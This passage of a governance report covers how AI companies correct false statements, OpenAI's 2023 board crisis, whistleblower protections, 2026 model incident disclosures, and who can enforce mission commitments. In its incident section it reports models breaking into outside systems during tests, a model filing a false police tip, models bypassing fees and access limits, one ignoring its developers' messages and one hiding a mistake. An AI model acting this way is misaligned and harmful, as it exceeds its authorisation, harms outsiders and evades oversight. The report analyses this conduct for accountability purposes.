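The correction should be as prominent as the original. If the chief executive made the claim from a personal account, the correction should appear there too. The original page needs a note at the top with the old claim, the correct one and the period when the page was wrong. Correcting in stages is faster than correcting everything at once but risks a second correction.

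Finally, the board decides on consequences and on how much of the investigation to publish. An honest mistake may call only for better checking, while someone who knew the claim was false could lose pay or their job. A full report lets outsiders judge the investigators' reasoning, but it may expose witnesses and help plaintiffs. A summary avoids both problems, but the board then chooses what to leave out. The summary should at least list every question the investigators examined and their answer to each.

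### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the nonprofit board that then governed all of OpenAI dismissed Altman as chief executive. In the announcement, OpenAI (2023) wrote that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered the board's work, but gave no example. The board also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chair. The remaining directors were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three independent members: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

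The announcement also made two forecasts that proved wrong almost immediately. The board said Brockman would remain at the company, but he resigned in protest. It also expected a "seamless transition" under Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom it made interim chief executive, but Fortune (2023) reported that she moved to rehire Altman. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft and complaining that the directors had "never provided any written evidence". Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. On November 21 OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who stayed on the board.

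The directors explained so little about Altman's dismissal that staff got their fullest explanation from Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, who had not taken part in the decision. The day after the dismissal, he told them that it had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He attributed it to a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board.

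Toner gave the directors' side in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund and had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Altman replied that he disagreed with her recollection of events. If Toner is right about the safety processes, the directors could not have checked what OpenAI told the public about safety, because their information was wrong.

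### The WilmerHale review

The new board assigned two of its members, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, to oversee a review, and they chose the law firm WilmerHale on December 8, 2023, according to OpenAI (2023). Neither had been a director at the time of the dismissal, which made them better placed to judge it than D'Angelo. But they were not entirely detached. California Insider reports that Altman's conditions for returning included dismissing the old board and vetting a new one with the approval of Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive.

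WilmerHale's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. On March 8, 2024, OpenAI announced that the review was complete and that Altman would rejoin the board. OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the investigation report (OODA Loop, 2024).

According to OpenAI's summary, the lawyers found that the board dismissed Altman because of a loss of trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development, finances, or statements to investors, customers or business partners. They also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. The lawyers concluded that the directors had the authority to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

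WilmerHale also concluded that the November 17 statement accurately described the board's decision and its reasons. This means only that the directors had given their real reasons. The summary leaves open whether they were right that Altman had misled them, which most people wanted to know. It is also hard to reconcile with Toner's account, since a complaint that Altman misinformed directors about safety processes is about both trust and safety. With the full report, readers could have seen whether the lawyers rejected that complaint or treated it as a matter of trust alone.

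### What the witnesses said under oath

Most of these people testified under oath in 2026 in Musk's unsuccessful suit against OpenAI. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) covered Toner's testimony, and Lopatto (2026) and SiliconANGLE (2026) covered Altman's.

| Subject | Toner | Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Why the board acted | A "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour, not any single act | "Misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" |
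| Deception | Altman had misled the directors | He was "not trying to deceive the board" |
| How people learned what was happening | She found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter | The directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid, and would not explain why |

Other witnesses supported Toner. In recorded testimony, Murati described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Musk's lawyer told Altman that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman answered that he was unaware of their testimony but did not agree, The Mendocino Voice reported.

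Sutskever started the process by approaching Toner. He had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In an October 2025 deposition, he said he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo by disappearing email because he feared leaks. Much of the memo relied on screenshots from Murati, and he admitted that he had not checked some of the claims with the people they concerned. The directors' case therefore depended heavily on two executives who, within days, both wanted Altman back.

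Several people who had worked closely with Altman testified to complaints similar to the directors', so it is hard to maintain that the directors invented theirs. The testimony also supports the part of Altman's account that WilmerHale had confirmed, that nobody gave him a chance to respond. The directors and Altman still disagree about his intent. The verdict did not settle that, because the case was about OpenAI's charitable purpose and not about whether the board was right to dismiss him.

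ChatGPT is a weaker example than it sounds, because OpenAI launched it as a research preview and developers had been able to use similar models for months. A manager might honestly have thought it too minor for the board. Toner testified that she wasn't surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed". This reflects badly on Altman, but also on the directors, who could have adopted a rule about which launches management had to tell them about beforehand.

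### What the directors needed before they acted

The board needed a short, dated list more than a long memo. Each entry should have stated what Altman told the directors, the document that contradicted it, and his explanation. Someone other than the accuser should have checked the list. The minutes should also have recorded the alternatives, such as a formal warning or new reporting rules, and why the directors rejected them. Before announcing who would run the company, the directors should have made sure that Murati supported the decision and that Brockman would stay.

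With such a list, and after questioning Sam Altman, the directors could have published a statement like this invented example: "On three occasions this year, Sam Altman gave directors information about our safety reviews that company records contradict. We asked him about each, and his answers did not satisfy us. We have found no problem with the company's finances." This wording identifies the topic of the dispute without exposing a witness. The actual directors could not have used it because they had not questioned Altman.

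The directors may have had good reasons to say little. Altman could have sued for defamation, and the managers who had complained about him would have to work for him again if he returned. But those were reasons to make a neutral announcement, such as that the board had decided to change the company's leadership. The directors instead accused him of a lack of candour without giving details, so they took on the risks of an accusation and left employees unable to judge whether it was true.

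### Directors who speak for themselves

A month before the dismissal, Toner had published a paper, *Decoding Intentions*, with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. It examines how governments and companies can make their statements about AI believable, and recommends giving more weight to "costly signals", meaning promises and actions that would leave the speaker worse off if they turned out to be false. One of its examples is Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude, which the paper contrasts with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to set off among competitors.

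The New York Times reported that Altman had reprimanded Toner over the paper and told colleagues that it was harmful while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. He wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight". Toner defended the paper as academic analysis. She later alleged that Altman had lied to other directors in response to get her off the board, which is part of the account he disputes.

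Altman had a point that a director's words carry weight. Few readers will separate a director's private research from what the director knows from serving on the board, and a regulator might quote the research. But a chief executive should not discipline a director, since directors have to be free to judge the chief executive. Altman could have taken the complaint to the whole board or published a reply.

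A reasonable policy would require directors to tell the chair before they publish anything about the company, to state their role, and to leave out confidential information. The company could ask them to correct factual errors but could not veto their opinions. If anyone proposes removing a director over a publication, the other directors should hear from that director, not just from the chief executive. Christiano's personal statement on joining the Foundation's board suggests OpenAI will need such a policy.

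### Staff who want to speak

In March 2024, OpenAI's board announced improvements that included an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors. Two months later, Vox reported that people leaving the company had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, or risk losing equity they had already earned. They also could not mention the agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, expecting to give up about 85% of his family's wealth.

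On May 18, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the threat to do so, and that he was embarrassed. Vox then published corporate documents with his signature that gave the company this power. His signature does not prove he knew, since executives sign many documents they have not read closely, but a lawyer could have found the documents before he posted. On May 23, within a week of the first report, OpenAI wrote to former employees to say it would not cancel their equity and to release them from their non-disparagement promise, unless it was mutual. OpenAI handled this part of the correction properly by writing quickly and directly to the people affected. What the directors knew about the terms is not public, but they had set up a hotline when no one had told the public that former staff could lose equity for speaking.

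In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from going to regulators. An SEC rule forbids anyone, including private companies, from impeding a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such reports.

Several laws now protect whistleblowers at AI companies, but each has gaps.

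| Law | Who is protected | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 |
| California's general whistleblower law | Any employee | What they reasonably believe is a violation of law |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies and their contractors | Suspected fraud on investors |
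| Dodd-Frank Act | People who report to the SEC | Securities violations. They can receive 10% to 30% of penalties if these exceed $1 million |

SB 53 does not itself protect a marketing employee who reports a false claim about catastrophic risk. But it makes the claim illegal, so the state's general law should protect the employee if they report it to the government or a manager. None of the four laws broadly protects an employee who tells a journalist about something dangerous but legal. A board that wants to hear about such dangers has to offer its own reporting channel, and former employees must be free to use it.

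### How Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed incidents in 2026

The incidents of 2026 required both companies to decide how quickly to publish information they did not yet fully understand.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations' systems | From April | July 24 | July 30 |
| An earlier Anthropic model broke into outside systems | January | August | September 9 |
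| Anthropic's model sent police a false tip | July 18 | By October 7 | October 9 |
| OpenAI's models misbehaved in six cases | From October 2025 | In the six months before disclosure, according to OpenAI | September 16 |

Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The next day it identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company notified its testing partner and began contacting the three organisations on July 27. It had not reached one of them when it published on July 30. The other two had not noticed the intrusions and might never have found out otherwise.

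Anthropic published its findings a week after starting its review, which is very fast, but its explanation of why the incidents happened was partly wrong. It wrote that they were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had been told it had no internet access and believed the real systems were part of a simulation. By August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described both a security failure and two alignment problems.

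On September 9 Anthropic withdrew the July explanation. It had rerun its model Claude Mythos 5 from points in the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model's behavior did not meaningfully change unless the evidence was unambiguous. The July post had also presented one model's decision to stop as encouraging, but in most reruns that model kept attacking. Anthropic wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". Its first search had also missed some test runs, including a fourth incident, so it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

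The facts reported in July held up much better than the explanation. The explanation was also convenient for Anthropic, which had used it to distinguish its incidents from OpenAI's. A board could ask staff to publish within days what happened and who was affected, but to withhold any explanation of the causes until someone has tested it, especially if it makes the company look better.

Anthropic took much longer to disclose the false police tip. On July 18 a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was making up and performing example tasks on random web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7. They found it marked as spam, so no detective had acted on it. Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI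 Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) reports that the police were angry that nobody had informed them for months. The delay between the tip and the notice was 81 days, though it is often given as two months.

Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report on this and similar cases, such as Claude getting around a fee or an access restriction to reach data. The report called the real-world impact minimal and did not name the organisations, partly at their request. Anthropic had notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company also cut live web access for internal evaluations. "Minimal" is fair as a description of the outcome, but Anthropic was lucky that a filter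 caught the tip. A false lead in a murder case could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person, so the police needed to hear about it long before the public did.

Outsiders sometimes published before the company did. The UK's AI Security Institute reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in its tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on October 23 alongside an independent report, identified such actions in nine of 43 runs. Because the public already knew the main facts, Anthropic could take eleven weeks to explain the incident without leaving people uninformed.

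OpenAI adopted a formal process after criticism over an incident in which its agents filled a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known about the incident for weeks and said nothing. The deadlines in the EU's code of practice did not clearly apply, because they concern security breaches and serious harm.

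OpenAI's disclosure process dates from September 16. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams then review it. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that OpenAI will disclose a case that is ready within six business days and one that needs a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations, usually those involving other organisations, take longer. OpenAI may publish an early notice in those cases, but security and legal obligations can delay the details.

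This is more predictable than Anthropic's approach, and it favours disclosure when staff are unsure how much a case matters. But the cases most likely to harm outsiders go on the slowest track. A false police tip could take longer to disclose than a spreadsheet mistake that a model hid. The board could fix this by setting a separate deadline, perhaps three days, for telling anyone the model has affected.

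OpenAI published six reports with the process. In one case, an unreleased model had written itself instructions to ignore its developers' messages. Fried and Sabin date the earliest case to October 2025, while OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes behaviour observed "in the last six months". These accounts could both be right if OpenAI found the older cases later, but readers cannot tell how long OpenAI knew about a case before disclosing it unless each report states when the behaviour occurred and when OpenAI found it.

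Very little is public about either board's role. Anthropic's posts of July 30 and August 31 do not mention its directors or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's directors had a personal reason to ask about the incidents, since they were about to become liable for the registration statement. At OpenAI, employees who think a case should be public can appeal to senior leadership, according to Fried and Sabin. The appeal would be more credible if it could then go to the Safety and Security Committee, because a disclosure may embarrass the leaders who decide on it.

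### Correcting a statement during a lawsuit

Once someone sues, or seems likely to, lawyers usually advise a company to say as little as possible. A plaintiff can use the company's own words against it, and a correction can prompt further suits. A company that publishes an investigation may also lose its right to keep the underlying interviews confidential. Federal evidence rules generally bar a plaintiff from using a later repair to prove that the company was negligent, but they do not reliably protect a blog post explaining why the repair was necessary.

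Staying silent carries legal risks of its own. The longer a false safety claim stays on the website, the more people rely on it and the harder it becomes for executives to argue that they acted in good faith. Some federal courts also require a company to correct a statement to investors that was false when it was made. The company can seldom hide the facts for long, because plaintiffs can demand its documents.

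General Motors published a great deal during litigation over faulty ignition switches, which cut power to moving cars and disabled their airbags. Its board hired Anton Valukas of the law firm Jenner & Block to investigate, and his report of more than 300 pages became public in June 2014, while many suits were pending. The company dismissed 15 employees. Plaintiffs then demanded the lawyers' interview notes, but a federal judge ruled in 2015 that General Motors could keep them confidential even though the report was public. In April 2017, Wells Fargo's independent directors published a 110-page report on how staff had opened accounts without customers' permission, and took back another $75 million in pay from two former executives.

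Both boards acted after officials had already exposed much of the wrongdoing, so they had less to lose than a company that reveals a problem first. A company also can't assume that it can keep a report confidential. In 2020 a court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned the report for business reasons even without the lawsuits.

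Directors can commission two investigations, a confidential one for legal advice and a technical one that they plan from the start to publish. Anthropic's arrangement with METR could serve as the technical one, since METR can read transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and employees may share confidential information with it. OpenAI published its own report on the Hugging Face attack and also commissioned an independent one.

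The correction can be brief. A company could write: "In June we stated that we monitor every test. That was wrong for tests between May 1 and July 7, and monitoring now covers them." This wording corrects the record without discussing fault, which the company can leave to the court. If lawyers still advise against publishing, the directors should ask what harm the correction would do and who might be hurt without it. The decision belongs to the directors, and they should record their reasons in the minutes, along with a date for reviewing it within a few weeks.

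## Who can enforce the documents when the board does not

If directors ignore a conflict between what a company says and what its governance documents require, someone else has to act. State attorneys general, stockholders, donors, members of the public and the body that appoints the directors can all try to enforce the documents, but their powers differ greatly.

| Who | What they can do | What they need | Public record by early December 2026 |
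|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Remove OpenAI Group's directors | A vote of its own board | No removals since the restructuring |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Remove four of Anthropic's seven directors | A decision by its trustees | Several appointments, no removals |
| Attorneys general | Sue to protect charitable assets | Only their own decision to act | Conditions agreed in 2025, no suit under them |
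| Stockholders | Inspect records and sue on the company's behalf | One share for records, far more for some suits | Almost no rulings on the duty to balance interests |
| Donors | Sue over the purpose of their gift | Proof of that purpose, and a suit filed in time | Musk lost in May 2026 |
| Members of the public | Sue under consumer law | Lost money or property | One suit pending |

### The bodies that appoint directors

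The OpenAI Foundation could act fastest because, under its memorandum with the California Attorney General, its board can remove OpenAI Group's directors without a court's permission. If the Group's board let a false safety claim stand, the Foundation could replace the directors with people willing to correct it.

The vote would be the hard part of removing a Group director, because nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the Group's board. If all eleven attended and a simple majority decided, a removal would take six votes. Kolter and Christiano, the only two without a seat on the Group's board, would have to persuade at least four others to vote against themselves or their close colleagues. The Foundation could prepare for this by giving a committee of its Foundation-only directors the power to investigate the Group's board and recommend removals.

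*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and a general stockholder vote elects the other three. The trust can also remove the directors it elects. Voting together, those four could normally outvote the other three and order a correction. The trustees cannot order one themselves, because Anthropic's filing denies them any authority over daily management or strategy, though they can give advice (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

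The business ethicist Ewan Kingston notes that directors elected by the trust first became a majority of the board on April 14, 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. Another trust-elected director resigned the next month, and the seat was still empty in early October, which is a slow response from a body whose main power is to fill seats.

The trustees themselves are also fairly hard to hold to account. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and they choose new trustees by majority vote. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue them, so the trust agreement lets the company enforce it, along with groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough.

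Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the trust if they act together. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the employees' special stock would serve as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. The founders' 50.1% of the general vote therefore seems not to be enough to overrule the trust without the employees' agreement.

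Outside investors had much more influence while Anthropic was private. *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the older rule, under which changing the trust required either 85% of the general voting power or the joint agreement of the founders, holders of at least half of the earliest preferred stock, and holders of at least three quarters of the remaining voting preferred stock. Public investors now have a minority of the votes, so they cannot overrule the trust on their own.

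How well the new rule protects the trust depends on Anthropic's staff. They work for the founders and many own stock, so they may side with the founders in a dispute over money. But many joined because of the mission, and OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 that employees can decide whether a board's decision stands. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, although he thinks it looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The four trustees serving in October came from global health, central banking, national security and physics, which supports that description.

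### Whether mission guardians do more harm than good

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) object to giving anyone this kind of power over a company that raises money from investors. They worry that the people who hold it, whom they call "self-appointed mission guardians", will overreach and so damage both the company and the mission they are supposed to protect. Other critics usually worry that guardians will give in to investors.

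The paper's main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission and choose its own members. Any disputes stayed private for about two decades. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in territories controlled by Israel, and its independent board refused to renew the Israeli licensee's contract despite Unilever's objections.

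*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes the consequences. Several American states sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings in Unilever, and the company's market value fell by at least $20 billion over the following months. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories, which the directors had tried to prevent. It later spun off its ice-cream business.

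Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's dismissal of Altman. The directors put the investors' money at risk and lost the dispute within days, and several safety researchers later left the company. Fried told Gioino that the new structure constrains OpenAI's directors little more than the old one did. He does not expect them to do anything drastic soon, but he thinks a structure has to work for decades, including under less agreeable successors.

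Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The ice-cream dispute cannot explain the whole fall in Unilever's shares, because Unilever warned in the same week as the Ben & Jerry's announcement that rising costs would squeeze its margins, and in January 2022 investors disliked its bid for GSK's consumer health business. Only three companies have ever had guardians of this kind, so two failures are too few to show how often they fail. A guardian who prevents a bad decision by objecting in private also leaves no public record.

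The strongest reply is that the guardians failed because they had too little power. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article on Ben & Jerry's, blames a parent company that nobody could restrain. Unilever signed away the rights the independent board was trying to protect. Variant's *AI Governance*, an essay from a venture capital firm, argues that guardians need a right to block specific actions, such as releasing a model that has crossed a defined risk threshold. If they only have a right to be consulted, the board can listen and go ahead anyway. They also need protection from removal. Google, which had no guardians, could drop its pledge on weapons without asking anyone, so going without them is hardly safer for the mission.

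This reply works well for Ben & Jerry's but less well for OpenAI, because no clause in a certificate could have made more than 700 employees stay. A better lesson from 2023 may be that guardians should have narrow powers they can use without a crisis. Delaying one model or correcting one announcement does not force staff to choose between the board and the chief executive the way dismissing the chief executive does. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a power of this kind, while Anthropic's trustees mostly have to work through the directors they elect.

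Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because a large enough majority of investors could end the trust and remove its directors. Fried called this a "kill switch" and expected it to keep the guardians from going too far. But he was describing Anthropic when it was private, and since the listing, the power to overrule the trust appears to have moved to the founders and employees. Trustees therefore have less reason to fear angry investors and more reason to fear the executives they are supposed to check. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026) noted that even investors' power to end the trust might make guardians less effective on safety, a concern that is greater when management holds that power.

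### Attorneys general

A charity's beneficiaries are often too numerous or too vaguely defined to sue, as with OpenAI, whose beneficiaries are all of humanity, so the state acts for them. California law gives the state's attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts, making sure charities follow their founding documents, and protecting their assets. The law also covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California, including the OpenAI Foundation, a Delaware corporation. California's attorney general can demand records and ask a court to recover misused assets, remove directors, or order a charity to follow its purpose. Delaware's attorney general also supervises the Foundation.

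The attorneys general of California and Delaware can sue without showing that they lost anything themselves. The assets they protect include the OpenAI Foundation's stock in OpenAI Group and probably its right to choose the Group's directors. That right would be worth a great deal to a buyer, and if the Foundation gave it up for too little, the states could challenge the deal as a misuse of charitable property.

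The memorandum gives California another way to take OpenAI to court. Suppose the Foundation's board quietly took away the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a model's release. OpenAI would have broken its promises to let the committee keep this power and to tell California in advance about material changes to the committee's authority. The attorney general's office might find out at a regular meeting or from a whistleblower. It would ask for the documents and tell OpenAI to restore the power. If OpenAI refused, the state could sue in San Francisco Superior Court, where both sides have agreed to resolve disputes. The memorandum does not require mediation or a waiting period first. It also sets no penalties, so the state would probably ask the judge to order OpenAI to reverse the change.

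Only California could sue to enforce the memorandum. The agreement is between the attorney general and the Foundation, and its terms apply to nobody else, so an employee or a rival charity cannot enforce it. OpenAI Group is not a party either, although many of the promises concern what it will do. If the Group failed to publish its annual report on the mission, the state would have to sue the Foundation under the memorandum and rely on the Foundation to make the Group comply.

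OpenAI cannot leave the memorandum without California's written consent. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure makes it hard to list its shares at a good price, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to change the agreement. The attorneys general would then have some of the bargaining power they had in 2025, when OpenAI needed them not to object.

Neither state has publicly gone to court over the restructuring agreements. California's November suit over OpenAI's safety assurances relies on consumer and nuisance law. An attorney general can decline a case because of staff shortages, politics or poor evidence, and the public cannot compel one to act. In California, a private person, called a relator, can sue on the state's behalf, but only with the attorney general's permission.

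Attorneys general have much less power over Anthropic, which has never been a charity. They can sue it for deceiving consumers or breaking SB 53, but they have no general duty to check that it follows its mission.

### Stockholders and section 367

Under Section 367 of the Delaware Code, stockholders of a public benefit corporation can sue to enforce the directors' balancing duty if they together own enough shares on the day they sue. In a private company, the minimum is 2% of the outstanding shares. In a listed company, it is 2% or shares with a market value of $2 million, whichever is less.

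OpenAI Group is private. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* put its value at $850 billion in May 2026, so the 2% stake needed to sue would be worth about $17 billion. Reaching that would take 1,700 employees with $10 million of stock each. The Foundation and Microsoft could each sue alone, but the Foundation can already replace the directors, and Microsoft has little reason to spend money defending the mission.

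Anthropic's threshold dropped sharply when it listed. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion. At the November 20 closing price of $88.91, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion.

| | OpenAI Group | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Private | Listed |
| Approximate value | $850 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| Value of 2% | $17 billion | $30 billion |
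| Alternative threshold | None | $2 million |
| Smallest stake that can sue | $17 billion | $2 million, or 22,495 shares at $88.91 |

A wealthy individual or a pension fund can therefore meet Anthropic's threshold, as can 225 people with 100 shares each. If the price fell to $60, shareholders would need a combined 33,334 shares, because the threshold depends on the market value on the day they sue. If OpenAI listed its shares, its threshold would also fall to $2 million.

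The Delaware Code also requires these plaintiffs to meet the usual conditions for suing on a company's behalf, including having owned shares at the time of the conduct they object to. Someone who first bought Anthropic stock in November cannot use this kind of suit to challenge the changes made to its Responsible Scaling Policy the previous February. An advocacy group that wants to challenge future decisions would have to buy shares beforehand.

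Even if plaintiffs clear these hurdles, section 365 protects directors who were informed and had no conflict of interest. Almost no cases have required courts to apply the balancing duty since Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013. Plaintiffs could also sue to put profit ahead of the mission. For example, an investor who disliked Anthropic's pause in releasing new models could argue that the directors had neglected the stockholders' interests.

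Section 367's threshold applies only to claims about balancing. A stockholder with a single share can bring an ordinary oversight suit alleging that directors ignored warnings about a false safety statement. The threshold may also not apply to OpenAI's mission-only clause, because directors do not balance anything under it, but no court has decided this.

### Getting the company's records

A stockholder needs evidence before suing, and section 220 of Delaware's corporation law can help them get it. Any stockholder can demand to inspect the company's records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing, but they must give a credible reason for the suspicion. If the company refuses or does not answer within five business days, they can ask the Court of Chancery to order the inspection.

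Before 2025 the court sometimes ordered companies to hand over emails as well as formal board papers. Boeing's stockholders received more than 630,000 pages before they filed their complaint about the 737 MAX. In March 2025 Delaware narrowed the right to a list of records. It includes:

- the certificate of incorporation and the bylaws
- minutes of board and committee meetings
- materials given to the board or a committee in connection with actions it took
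- communications to stockholders generally from the past three years
- annual financial statements from the past three years
- questionnaires on whether directors and officers are independent

A stockholder seeking company records must now describe the purpose and the records "with reasonable particularity", and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. The company can also insist on confidentiality, so a stockholder who finds a contradiction may not be free to publish it.

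These records would still reveal a contradiction like the one at Clovis. They are less useful if the contradiction never reached the board. Suppose an engineer emailed a manager that nobody had run the safety tests the company advertised. The stockholder would get that email only by showing a compelling need for it and proving, by clear and convincing evidence, that it was necessary to the investigation. That is difficult without knowing what is in the email.

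The wording may also leave a smaller gap. Directors sometimes hear a safety briefing without voting on anything, and a company could then argue that the slides were not connected with an "action". A board that wants its oversight to be visible should end such briefings with a recorded decision, even if only to ask for more tests.

Companies with poor records get less protection. If a company has no board minutes, the court can order it to produce their functional equivalent, which may include emails, so directors cannot hide a discussion just by not keeping minutes.

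### Donors and Musk's suit against OpenAI

Donors usually cannot sue over how a charity uses their money, because the gift is complete and the attorney general supervises the charity. An exception may apply when someone gives money for a stated purpose, because the gift can then create a charitable trust that obliges the charity to use the money for that purpose.

Musk argued that this had happened at OpenAI. He had given it about $38 million, or $44 million according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. He sued in state court in early 2024 and refiled in federal court that August. The alleged trust rested on what SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026) calls "a set of understandings", which Musk drew from several documents rather than a single signed agreement.

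| Date | Statement | Public or private |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Altman's emails to Musk proposed a project whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit | Private |
| December 2015 | OpenAI's certificate of incorporation provided that the company was not organised for anyone's private gain | Public |
| December 2015 | OpenAI's launch announcement promised work for humanity, free from the need to make a financial return | Public |
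| September 2017 | After Musk threatened to stop giving money, Altman wrote that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure | Private |

The public statements described a general purpose, and the emails connected that purpose to Musk's money. That connection matters because a charity could hardly owe an enforceable duty to everyone who read its launch announcement. But the emails were informal, and Altman's expression of enthusiasm in 2017 was not a promise that OpenAI would never create a profit-making subsidiary.

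Two claims by Musk, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, went to trial in Oakland in 2026. His lawyer told the jurors that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity". OpenAI's lawyer replied that Musk "didn't get his way at OpenAI" and had sued only after starting a competitor. Musk's side had estimated the wrongful gains of OpenAI and Microsoft at between $79 billion and $134 billion, far more than he had donated.

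On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline to sue. According to *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* (Swift and Miller, 2026), the jury found that he had known about OpenAI's conduct before August 5, 2021, three years before the federal filing. Musk had argued that the three years should start later, when he discovered the alleged wrongdoing.

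The verdict was advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected it. She accepted it at once, and Michigan Public (2026) quotes her as saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she dismissed the claims as untimely.

Musk said he would appeal because the jury "never actually ruled on the merits", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Musk Loses Blockbuster OpenAI Suit as Jury Says Too Late* (2026). He is right that it didn't, but that is not a reason to reverse the decision. He would have to show that the claims were on time, and Gonzalez Rogers suggested that this would be difficult. The question of when someone learned of something is mostly factual, and appeals courts seldom overturn factual findings.

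The verdict therefore did not decide whether the early statements created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI broke it, or whether Altman and Brockman enriched themselves unfairly. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jurors also did not decide the claim that Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself acted improperly by trying to hire its staff for a rival business. OpenAI can accurately say that it won, but it would be misleading to say that the court had approved its change from a nonprofit.

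The decision does not bind the attorneys general, who were not parties. California's attorney general has ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, so the state could in principle still challenge some of OpenAI's conduct from 2019, when OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary. But the state agreed not to object to the 2025 restructuring, which would make a broad challenge to the new structure harder.

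Other donors can avoid Musk's problem by writing the purpose into a gift agreement, naming who may enforce it, and suing within three years of learning about a change. A charity benefits from announcing changes openly, since a donor who read a clear announcement cannot easily claim to have discovered the change years later. A vague description may delay the start of the period for suing.

### Members of the public

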